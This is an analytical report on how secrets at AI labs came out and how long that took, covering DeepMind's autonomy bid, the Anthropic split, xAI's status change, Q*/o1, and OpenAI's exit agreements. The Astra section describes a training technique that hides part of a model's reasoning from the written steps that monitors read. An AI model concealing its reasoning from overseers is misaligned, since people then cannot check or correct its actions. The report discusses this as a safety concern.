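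Those negotiations became public through The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, in which Parmy Olson discussed her exclusive that Google had ended the talks a month earlier. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, listed two of DeepMind's proposals, a partial spin-out and a nonprofit-style legal structure. DeepMind's managers felt that no single company should control such powerful technology, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). But *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* pointed out that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from its research, so it had little reason to agree. Google decided instead that an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives would review DeepMind's work, which was close to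 the opposite of what 1843 had described.

The failure of the talks leaked within weeks. Hassabis told staff about it on a video call in April 2021, and the Journal published its story on 21 May. The talks had gone on for years by then. Olson reported that DeepMind's leaders told employees of the plan to separate at a company retreat in Scotland in 2017. If so, hundreds of people may have known about the plan for almost four years before it reached the press.

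DeepMind's staff may have kept quiet about the plan for independence because they wanted it to succeed. Most of them presumably liked the idea, and a leak could have embarrassed Google and ended the negotiations. Once Google had said no, a leak could no longer harm the plan, and disappointed employees had a reason to talk.

Olson later covered the talks in a book, *Supremacy* (2024). Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis can describe what he wanted and when, which Olson's anonymous sources could only infer. But he was still working for Google when he spoke to Mallaby, and had reason to be tactful about his employer. Neither side sued the other, and the text of the ethics agreement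 apparently remains unpublished after more than twelve years.

DeepMind lost more of its independence in August 2026. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, and Google didn't appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported the next day that some employees saw the lower title as a further loss of influence for the lab.

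Within five days of the announcement, three engineers had told Fortune much the same (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). One called it a "small step" in a trend. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

The announcement itself has no lag. But another of the engineers said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while, and it's hard to say when such a gradual change happened or how long it stayed hidden.

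### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of December 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela. OpenAI announced the departure in friendly terms, saying that it supported the move and that the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted seven former OpenAI leaders who formed Anthropic.

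The Financial Times published a less friendly version in late May 2021, when Anthropic announced its first large funding round. Two people familiar with the split told the paper that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. That is a first-report lag of about five months, far shorter than for Musk's bid. The Financial Times reported little about what the people involved had done to each other.

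Two later disclosures made the dispute look much more like a struggle for power. In Sutskever's 2025 deposition, Musk's lawyers asked him about a part of his memo on Amodei's conditions, which were that he run all of OpenAI's research and that Brockman be fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

Amodei blamed Altman in private notes that the New Yorker reported in April 2026. According to the notes, Altman once told the Amodeis that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela then brought in the executive, who denied saying it. Altman remembers the conversation differently and says he accused them only of political behavior.

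Both accounts come from participants in the quarrel. Sutskever ran research alongside Amodei and was close to Brockman, and Amodei had built OpenAI's main competitor by the time his notes became public. But the accounts are compatible. A researcher who distrusts his chief executive might well demand more authority, which the chief executive might well see as a coup. The Financial Times' explanation could also be correct, since people who disagree about a company's direction often come to disagree about who should run it.

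The documentation lag was just under five years for Sutskever's testimony and about five years and three months for the notes. By then the two companies were no longer polite about each other. Andrew Marantz said in the WNYC Studios interview that the rivalry between the heads of the AI companies was "often personal" and "often petty". Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) credited the two companies' rivalry with speeding up the whole AI boom.

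The number of people who knew the details in 2020 is uncertain. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's senior managers must have known a good deal, and colleagues who worked with both groups would have noticed the tension.

### Why the secrets lasted

One explanation for these long silences is that few people knew about the disputes, and those who did had strong reasons to say nothing until they fell out or went to court. Musk's bid fits this well. OpenAI expected him to keep donating after he left and would have gained nothing by embarrassing him. Musk could say he left because of Tesla's interests rather than because he had lost. By 2023 neither reason applied, because he had long since stopped donating and was building a competitor.

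DeepMind fits the pattern less well, because so many people seem to have known. Its case suggests that employees' motives matter more than how many of them know, and that hundreds can keep a secret for years if most of them hope the plan will work.

In 2020, too, both OpenAI and the people leaving it had reasons to be discreet. Anthropic's founders needed to raise money and hire people, which is easier without a public feud, and OpenAI didn't want more of its researchers to follow them. Yet the outline of the dispute leaked within five months, well before the two companies were openly hostile. The details came out later, through a lawsuit to which Anthropic wasn't a party and a leak of Amodei's notes.

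Lawsuits seem to matter more for documenting these disputes than for first revealing them. Anonymous sources gave reporters the first account of all three, and Semafor's article came out almost a year before Musk sued. But only the disputes at OpenAI have produced sworn testimony, and the DeepMind dispute, which never went to court, is still the least documented.

These cases also leave out any disputes that never became public, perhaps because the parties reconciled or were paid enough to stay on good terms.

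### xAI's change of status

xAI's case is a useful test because it didn't depend on anybody talking. Musk formed the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its effect on society and a public report. By May 2024 the company had given up this status. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, about fifteen months later.

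MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that the evidence was in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Those records were public from the start, but the first report came more than a year later. Usually, press reports appear before the documents become public.

Parts of the explanation still apply, since probably few people at xAI dealt with the paperwork and the company had a good reason not to advertise it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission to benefit the public, so news that xAI had dropped its own public commitment would have been embarrassing.

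But the rest of the explanation fails. No insider fell out with Musk and called a reporter, and the lawsuit, which revealed much else, didn't reveal that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had good reason to look for damaging facts about xAI, and its December 2024 post even included a copy of xAI's Nevada registration. Yet the post still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, seven months after the change. On 5 May 2025, Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the AI companies with this status. Musk's lawyer repeated the mistake in a court filing against OpenAI that month, so even people working for Musk seem not to have known.

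Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, finally checked the register and found the filings. It noted that xAI had never published the social impact reports that people expect of such a company. Missing reports are easy to overlook because no event draws attention to them, but their absence could have prompted someone to check the register a year earlier.

Secrecy explains only part of the delay in reporting xAI's status. The rest was inattention, since journalists rarely reread a company's registration without a tip, and everybody involved thought they already knew xAI's status. xAI's name was famous, and a search would have taken a few minutes. The corporation that Birchall set up for Musk in 2017 had also gone through a public registry, but an outsider would have needed to know its name to find it, and then to guess its purpose.

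## How early does news of research milestones get out?

News of research tends to come out sooner than news of a fight over control. Many reporters want to know what the labs will release next, whereas hardly anyone thought to check xAI's registration. Reporters also have more people to ask about research, because a big project takes months and involves many staff, some of whom are proud of it or worried by it. A leak may show that a project exists, how capable the resulting AI is, or how it works, and readers who learn one of these may not learn the others for a long time.

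The longest gap between the first press report and public access was for OpenAI's o1, the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The press first reported on the project in November 2023, under the name Q*, and the public could try the model in September 2024.

### Q* and the letter to the board

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters offered a new explanation for his dismissal. It reported that several researchers had written to the directors about a discovery from Q* (pronounced "Q star") that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, hadn't seen the letter, and got no reply from the researchers said to have written it. One source said the new model could solve math problems at a grade-school level if it had enough computing power. That was modest, but language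 models were then unreliable at math, and the source said the result had made researchers very optimistic.

Reuters soon toned the story down. The first version called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst" for Altman's removal and cited a source who said Mira Murati had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". The revised version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), called the letter and the algorithm only "key developments" before the removal and said Murati's message merely acknowledged the project and a letter. It also said the researchers had written the letter, where the first version said they had sent it. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed even the revised account of Murati's message, saying that she had alerted staff to some media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

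The change to Murati's part matters most. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so she knew better than almost anyone at the company why the board had acted. If she had blamed the letter, that would have been strong evidence that it prompted the board's decision. The milder message doesn't show much, because OpenAI sent it after Reuters had asked about the story, and Murati may only have been warning staff about the coming article.

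Other reporters found sources who contradicted Reuters' story. One told Alex Heath of The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had nothing to do with the firing. The Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that Heath had one source against Reuters' two. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also said no letter had arrived and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one. People close to the directors should know whether the board received a letter. Reuters described its sources only as familiar with the matter, so they may have heard about the letter from a colleague.

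Three years later, nobody has published the letter. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, which covered more than 30,000 documents, doesn't mention one. Neither the review nor the later testimony supports the theory that a breakthrough led to Altman's removal. Some researchers may have written a letter and never sent it, which would make both sets of sources roughly right, but this is speculation.

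The project itself was real. After Altman returned, Heath asked him about Q*, and Altman called it an "unfortunate leak" and wouldn't say more. The Decoder noted that he could easily have dismissed the story if somebody had made it up.

### From Strawberry to o1

The next substantial reports came in July 2024, after OpenAI's leaders told a company meeting on 9 July that their systems were "on the cusp" of human-level problem-solving, the second of five levels on an internal scale. Bloomberg had the story and the document defining the levels within days, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

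That same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Q* was now called Strawberry. According to an internal document Reuters saw in May, OpenAI wanted Strawberry to enable its models to plan ahead, browse the web by themselves and carry out what the company called "deep research". Earlier in the year, two people had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*, and it answered science and math questions that no commercial model could handle.

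Reuters learned much less about the method. The document didn't explain it, and a source said it was a closely guarded secret even inside OpenAI. Sources did say Strawberry involved post-training, the stage in which a company refines a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. One compared Strawberry to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a Stanford technique from 2022 in which a model creates some of its own training data. These hints were useful, but not detailed enough for a rival to copy Strawberry.

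Two people who had worked on Strawberry told The Information that researchers hoped to release it as part of a chatbot "as soon as this fall". OpenAI released a preview of the model, renamed o1, to paying ChatGPT users on 12 September, as early as the researchers had hoped or slightly earlier (Fortune, 2024). The full o1 averaged 74 per cent on the AIME, a difficult math exam for American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

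Three of the researchers then discussed Project Strawberry in a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. In August 2025, TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* traced o1 back to a 2023 breakthrough that OpenAI first called Q* and then Strawberry. It also described a group called MathGen that had taught models to solve competition problems. Reuters had mentioned a "Math Gen" team in its 2023 story, which suggests that at least one source knew the research well.

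Reuters was right that Q* existed, that it was about mathematical reasoning, and that some people at OpenAI thought it was a breakthrough. It was also right about the plans for web research, since OpenAI later released a tool called Deep Research. Nobody has confirmed the letter or the danger it supposedly described, and the evidence suggests that Q* did not contribute to Altman's removal. Reuters' sources apparently knew much more about the research than about the board, as one would expect of OpenAI employees that month, when almost none of them knew why the directors had acted.

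The method is still only partly public. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve o1's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering. But it showed users only a summary of those steps, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. Brown compared the decision to keeping a model's weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A year later, TechCrunch reported that the techniques weren't new and that OpenAI's achievement was to combine them.

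### Bad news about the next model

Reports about Q* and Strawberry made OpenAI sound further ahead than its products suggested. But in November 2024, The Information reported, based on employee leaks, that the basic models behind products like ChatGPT were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was working on new techniques to compensate.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) reported that employees who had tested Orion, then OpenAI's next big model, said it was better than existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* added that Orion was better with language but not consistently better at programming.

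Employees at other labs had similar complaints. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter digest of several reports, said that Google staff were disappointed with the next version of Gemini despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed its largest Claude 3.5 model, which insiders said wasn't good enough to justify its size and cost. As one explanation for Orion's trouble, the digest said that OpenAI had trained it partly on text generated by other models, which employees said had made it too similar to those models.

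These reports are more credible than most leaks about capability because staff at three competing companies described the same problem, and it's hard to see what they gained by making their own models sound worse. Altman responded that "there is no wall", and Amodei said he saw no evidence of progress leveling off. Neither statement contradicts the employees, because a company can find another way to make progress even when a model disappoints the people who built it.

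The leak about Orion was roughly right about one way of building models, but it misled readers who took it as a forecast for the whole field. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and TechCrunch later wrote that by the end of 2024 several leading labs were getting diminishing returns from the traditional approach of training ever larger models on ever more text. But The Decoder was wrong to open its article by saying that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling". The reasoning techniques behind o1 had already provided another way to improve them, and by summer 2025 an OpenAI model had earned a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad.

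### Mythos and Astra

In March 2026, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos, a model it didn't announce until April, through a publishing error. No employee had to break confidentiality, so the incident is poor evidence of how well Anthropic's staff keep secrets. It shows that a company can lose control of an announcement even if no employee leaks anything.

OpenAI's Astra model is a rare case in which part of the method leaked. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique that makes a model cheaper to run but leaves some of its reasoning out of the written steps. Labs read those steps, often with the help of software, to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. The report cited an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Gizmodo, and said OpenAI had used the technique only to a limited degree. Researchers inside and outside the company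 worried that rivals would take it further, according to *OpenAI’s upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026), a summary on the small e-commerce news site Shopifreaks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They accepted that OpenAI had used the technique but objected to the emphasis, saying the company had restricted it so that people could still follow Astra's reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, found that several outside experts were also less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent.

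OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September and disclosed that it was "less monitorable", as US senator Richard Blumenthal noted in a letter to Altman six days later (Blumenthal, 2026). The leak's main point was therefore correct. The three safety staff OpenAI fired a month afterward have denied being the source, according to Forlini.

The leak came two days before the launch. Companies normally settle a model's design before training it, so some staff had presumably known about the technique for months. Outsiders learned of it too late to have much chance of influencing the release. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) appeared on 4 September, when customers were already using the model.

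### What gets out first

The existence of OpenAI's Q* project came out first, along with a crude idea of what it could do. Better evidence of its abilities followed about eight months later, and OpenAI described the method in general terms only when it launched o1. This order makes sense because a code name is easy to repeat and hundreds of employees may hear it in a meeting, while a source can describe a system's abilities only after using it or seeing a demonstration. Far fewer people understand how the system works, and a company guards that information most closely because competitors could use it.

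Sources also have less reason to leak a project's method than its results. An employee who wants to impress a reporter or warn the public can do so by describing the results. Few newspaper readers could follow the training details, and leaking them would mainly help competitors. Astra was an exception because the method itself was the safety concern, so explaining the concern meant describing at least part of the method.

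Employees leaked Orion's performance for a similar reason, since the disappointing results were themselves newsworthy. Readers still learned little about how OpenAI had built the model beyond its use of AI-generated text.

Reporters can rarely check claims about what a system can do. Reuters said in 2023 that it couldn't verify Q*'s capabilities, and in 2024 it couldn't tell whether the demonstration at OpenAI's company meeting was of Strawberry. These claims are easy to judge once a model is released and anyone can test it. Until then, readers depend on the few people who have seen the system, and they may misjudge the system's importance.

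### How long a lab holds a capability before announcing it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting group, guessed in April 2025 that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before it is announced. He didn't list the cases behind this estimate, which appears in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected the leaders of a project that had built artificial general intelligence to keep it secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government shutdown. He also expected them to need fewer people, since the AI could do much of the research.

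For o1, the gap between capability and launch depends on when the capability began. According to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, Brown said in an interview that the turning point came when the team let the model think for longer and saw it try different strategies and correct its own mistakes. The summary dates this to around October 2023, about eleven months before the launch, which is longer than Kokotajlo's range. But the Q* that Reuters described that autumn did grade-school math, and o1 was far better. The demonstrations of early 2024 are probably a fairer starting point. That gives a gap of somewhere between two and eight months, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate much better.

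Orion fits too, since employees had tested it by 9 November 2024 and OpenAI released it about three and a half months later. The true gap was longer, because a leak shows only that a capability existed by a certain date. The Mythos and Astra leaks can't test the estimate, because they came shortly before the announcements, when the models had already existed for an unknown time.

Kokotajlo's range is a plausible rule of thumb, but two cases aren't enough to confirm it. It also doesn't measure how long a project stays secret. If the turning point came in October 2023, the press knew about Q* within a month or two, and anyone who followed technology news could have known about the project for most of the time before o1's release. OpenAI hid the method and the quality of the results for much longer than it hid the project's existence.

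### Why readers discount true reports

By mid-July 2024, two months before o1 came out, reporters had good evidence that OpenAI was close to a large improvement in reasoning: an internal document, an account of a company meeting, and two sources who had seen demonstrations. Axios covered the meeting and the Strawberry project, though not the demonstrations, and still concluded that human reasoning was "somewhere on the horizon". It pointed out that eight months had passed since the first rumors and that OpenAI's latest product was just another version of ChatGPT. It also suspected that the labs were replacing one vague term with another.

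That skepticism was reasonable. If a reader has seen ten reports of secret breakthroughs and only two were real, the reader should give the next similar report about a one in five chance, even if it turns out to be true. Raising that to even odds would take evidence four times as likely to accompany a real breakthrough as an exaggerated one. An internal document might be enough. Another anonymous source who calls the result amazing probably wouldn't be, because exaggerated stories have such sources too.

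The company's response rarely clarifies the report. When Reuters asked OpenAI about Strawberry, a spokesperson avoided the question by saying that research into new capabilities was common in the industry.

Altman added to the speculation in early August 2024 by posting a photo of strawberries, and an anonymous account known for AI jokes began hinting at a "level two" breakthrough. Altman replied to one of its posts with "amazing tbh", which set off a wave of imitations, according to DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024). It became harder for readers to tell an informed leak from a stranger's guess or a chief executive's marketing.

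Around that time, people were making fun of chatbots that couldn't count the letter r in "strawberry". Brown said his team at OpenAI initially feared that someone had leaked the project's code name, Strawberry, but as far as they knew the joke was unrelated. His colleague Hunter Lightman said the project got its name because somebody in the room was eating strawberries.

Another problem with the 2023 report was that Reuters combined a sound claim about a math project with a doubtful one about a threat to humanity. Many people judged the story as a whole, so their opinion of the letter influenced their opinion of Q*, and vice versa. Retellings made this worse. Hetzner (2023) wrote in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that Murati had acknowledged a letter sent "by the board", but Reuters had described a letter sent to the board. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist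 who often criticizes AI companies, handled the uncertainty better. He was "pretty skeptical" of Q* and mocked it with a mistake by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, but he admitted that Bing's failures couldn't show whether Q* worked.

Competitors don't always act on inside knowledge. In another interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown recalled a colleague who had left for a competing lab after OpenAI discovered the new approach but before it announced o1. The colleague knew about the Strawberry models but thought OpenAI was overestimating their importance. The competing lab changed its whole research agenda only after o1 came out.

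## Why did OpenAI's exit agreements stay secret for years?

Reporters took about seven years to learn that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, whereas news of Q* reached them within months at most. The promise was part of a separation agreement, a contract employees are asked to sign when they leave, and it stayed secret even though hundreds of people had probably seen the contract. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed it on 17 May 2024, and within a week OpenAI had said it would drop the promise.

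### The clauses

Many companies ask departing employees to sign a release giving up the right to sue, usually in return for extra pay. OpenAI's release went much further. It included a non-disparagement clause, a promise with no end date not to criticize the company, even with true or public facts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, quotes the contract as covering "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way likely to hurt OpenAI's reputation. Unlike a defamatory statement, a disparaging one can be true.

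Another clause required the employee to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". People who had signed therefore couldn't explain why they weren't criticizing OpenAI, and outsiders could easily assume they had no complaints.

Anyone who broke these promises was liable for any damages OpenAI suffered, without limit. The forum post also claimed that the agreement banned any action that might harm OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading fits the wording better, since the clause lists employees, suppliers and investors. Another former employee had legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but most people don't want to test that in court against a company worth $80 billion.

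OpenAI also gave people little time to review the documents. Its separation letter allowed 60 days to sign, but Vox found two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another representative told a second employee that not signing "could impact your equity".

The main threat to departing employees was the loss of their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of a person's pay. Under the separation letter, employees had to sign the release to keep theirs. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI was offering to let people keep what they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

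At least one former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened instead to bar him from future tender offers, the occasional events where shareholders in a private company can sell their shares, if he didn't sign. Because OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock market, he would have had almost no other way to sell his. OpenAI could make someone's equity nearly useless this way while truthfully saying that it had never cancelled any.

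### What one employee stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in 2024. By not signing the exit agreement, he risked losing equity that TIME valued at about $2 million. He estimated that it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. These figures imply that the family would have had about $350,000 without it.

He would keep all of it if he signed and kept quiet, but could expect to be left with only the $350,000 if he refused. The worst choice was to sign and then criticize OpenAI, because he might lose the shares and also owe damages. If OpenAI had only barred him from tender offers, he would still have had $2 million on paper, but he couldn't have used it to buy a house, and in 2024 he had no idea when the company might go public.

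By giving up the $2 million, he would get the right to criticize OpenAI, and he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. For most people this is a terrible deal. An engineer who left on good terms would lose a lot of money for the right to post opinions that few people would read. So signing the contract is weak evidence that somebody approved of it, or of OpenAI.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, since OpenAI later said it had never taken any away, even from people who didn't sign. Piper's first article said he had to surrender it, as Kokotajlo believed at the time.

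### Six days in May

Because Kokotajlo refused to sign, he never promised to keep the agreement secret. He still had to follow the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, but he could say publicly that he had given up equity so that he could criticize the company later. He said this in comments on an internet forum.

Kokotajlo wasn't the only person who hadn't signed. The forum post lists a few others, though OpenAI may never have offered some of them the agreement. There was also the man who hired a lawyer. None of this had exposed the contract, probably because someone who refuses quietly still has equity to protect. Kokotajlo was unusual because he assumed he had lost his equity and said so.

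The heads of OpenAI's safety team resigned that same week, and people wondered why former employees were saying so little. Piper (2024) explained their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen the exit agreement and described its lifelong ban on criticism, secrecy clause and threat to equity. After publication, OpenAI told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

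On 18 May, Altman admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second article, published on 22 May, was based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a separation letter containing the threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement itself. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. The papers repeated the 60-day rule and allowed OpenAI to reduce a fired employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who could sell in a tender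 offer.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known. They prove that he signed papers giving OpenAI this power, but not that he had read the passages or knew how his staff were using them, and chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Still, these were unusual provisions about most of his employees' pay, and it's hard to believe that nobody ever explained them to him. When Vox asked how the provisions could have got into the papers without his knowledge, OpenAI didn't directly answer. Kwon's account also has a problem, because by his dating the team found the provision in about April, but Lightcap signed an agreement with the old terms as late as April 29.

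The same day, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from their existing clauses unless these were mutual, meaning OpenAI had also agreed not to criticize them. This exception probably covered some senior people who had negotiated their own terms.

When OpenAI released former employees from their exit agreements, some got an email saying only that the company did not "intend to enforce" the agreement. This was weaker than cancelling it, and the agreement could be changed only in a document that both sides signed. One man's email released him from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause, so he still couldn't say he had been under an agreement at all. He wrote to the personnel department for permission to mention it, and got it. By about the start of June, only five people had publicly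 said that OpenAI had released them. Many more had probably received the emails, but the secrecy clause made it difficult to tell.

### How long, and how many people

The agreement has two possible starting dates. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* traces the lifelong ban on criticism to 2017 at the latest. OpenAI was then only a nonprofit and had no equity to give, and an employee from that time said his exit agreement contained no threat to equity. Kwon's date of 2019, the year OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, is therefore plausible for that threat. This makes the first-report lag about seven years for the ban on criticism and five for the threat to equity. The documentation lag is almost the same, because Piper published the papers within days of her first article.

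The forum post counted more than 500 people who might have signed. Its authors built the list from the names of people who had left, so the count is best treated as an upper estimate of signers among the former employees they could find. Several people on the list wrote in to say they had never signed, and one of them had left too early to have any vested equity. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real number, but it was probably in the hundreds. The executives, lawyers and personnel staff who handled the papers also knew about the agreements.

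Most current employees apparently didn't know about the exit agreements and would only find out when they resigned. Karen Hao's 2020 profile had mentioned non-disclosure agreements, but these are common in Silicon Valley, so readers had no reason to suspect the exit agreements' other terms.

### Correlated silence

If hundreds of people know something scandalous and each decides independently whether to talk, it seems almost certain that one of them will tell a reporter. For example, if 500 people each have a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1 per cent.

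Now suppose instead that they all face the same threat. There is a 90 per cent chance that it works and nobody talks, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails, in which case each person has a 10 per cent chance of talking. Each person still has a 1 per cent chance of talking overall, but the secret now has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. Their silence is correlated because they keep quiet for the same reason, so adding more people does little to make a leak more likely. The numbers are invented, but the example also shows why secrecy can end suddenly, since about 50 people talk if the threat fails.

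OpenAI's former employees had the same contract and the same kind of equity at risk, and the company controlled when they could sell it. The first person to talk would take most of the risk, so each had a reason to wait for somebody else. The secrecy clause also kept them from finding out how many others objected. Once Kokotajlo had spoken and Piper had published, sources could see that they weren't alone, and Altman's denial gave people with documents a reason to show them to Piper.

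Money doesn't explain everybody's silence, though. One former employee, who went on to work at METR, which tests AI models, had signed the agreement and later sold all her OpenAI equity. She wrote in reply to the forum post that it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back, and that, as far as she could recall, fear of a penalty hadn't affected her decisions. She cared more about being known for keeping her promises, so that labs would trust her with confidential information, and she had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable criticism.

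In her experience, three other things did more to discourage researchers from speaking: ordinary confidentiality agreements, which already cover anything a person saw at work; informal retaliation, such as a lab making life harder for friends who still work there; and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. This is one person's account, and she was better placed than most because she had sold her shares. But these pressures apply to everyone at once, so researchers tend to stay silent together even when no one threatens their equity. The pressures also remained after the reforms of May 2024.

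### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, sent a follow-up letter to the agency's chairman. Whistleblowers gave the letter to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which passed it to reporters. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made it public on 13 July.

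Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even if the agreements themselves broke securities law.
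- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

According to Whistleblower Network News, the firm argued that the agreements might break several laws, including an SEC rule under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. So OpenAI probably couldn't legally have punished an employee for going to the SEC, but someone with no lawyer and seven days to read the contract might well not have known this.

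The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell current and former employees about their rights. Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of any revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations by 15 August. More than two years later, no fine or finding against OpenAI over these agreements appears to be public. The SEC often closes cases without telling anyone, so this doesn't clear OpenAI. But the press, rather than the regulator, brought about the only publicly known changes, most of them before the complaint.

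### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In mid-2024, a commenter on an internet forum wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement in return for a significant amount of money. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share.

One of Anthropic's co-founders replied that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that his had explicitly forbidden it. The co-founder then said he hadn't meant to deny that such agreements existed,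 and Anthropic released the former employee from his.

The commenter was therefore right about the main point, and the co-founder's first reply was misleading about the secrecy. But the co-founder said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied the promise to vested equity, and nobody, including the commenter, alleged that it had. Someone who refused to sign at Anthropic lost severance they hadn't yet earned, usually some weeks' or months' salary. Companies also tend to offer severance to people they dismiss rather than to everyone who resigns, so a smaller share of Anthropic's former employees probably saw the terms. Similar clauses are common in severance agreements at other start-ups.

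But the secrecy worked in much the same way. Anthropic began changing its agreements about two weeks after Piper's first article, but it didn't tell the public until a commenter accused it. The commenter might not have thought to raise the subject without the scandal at OpenAI.

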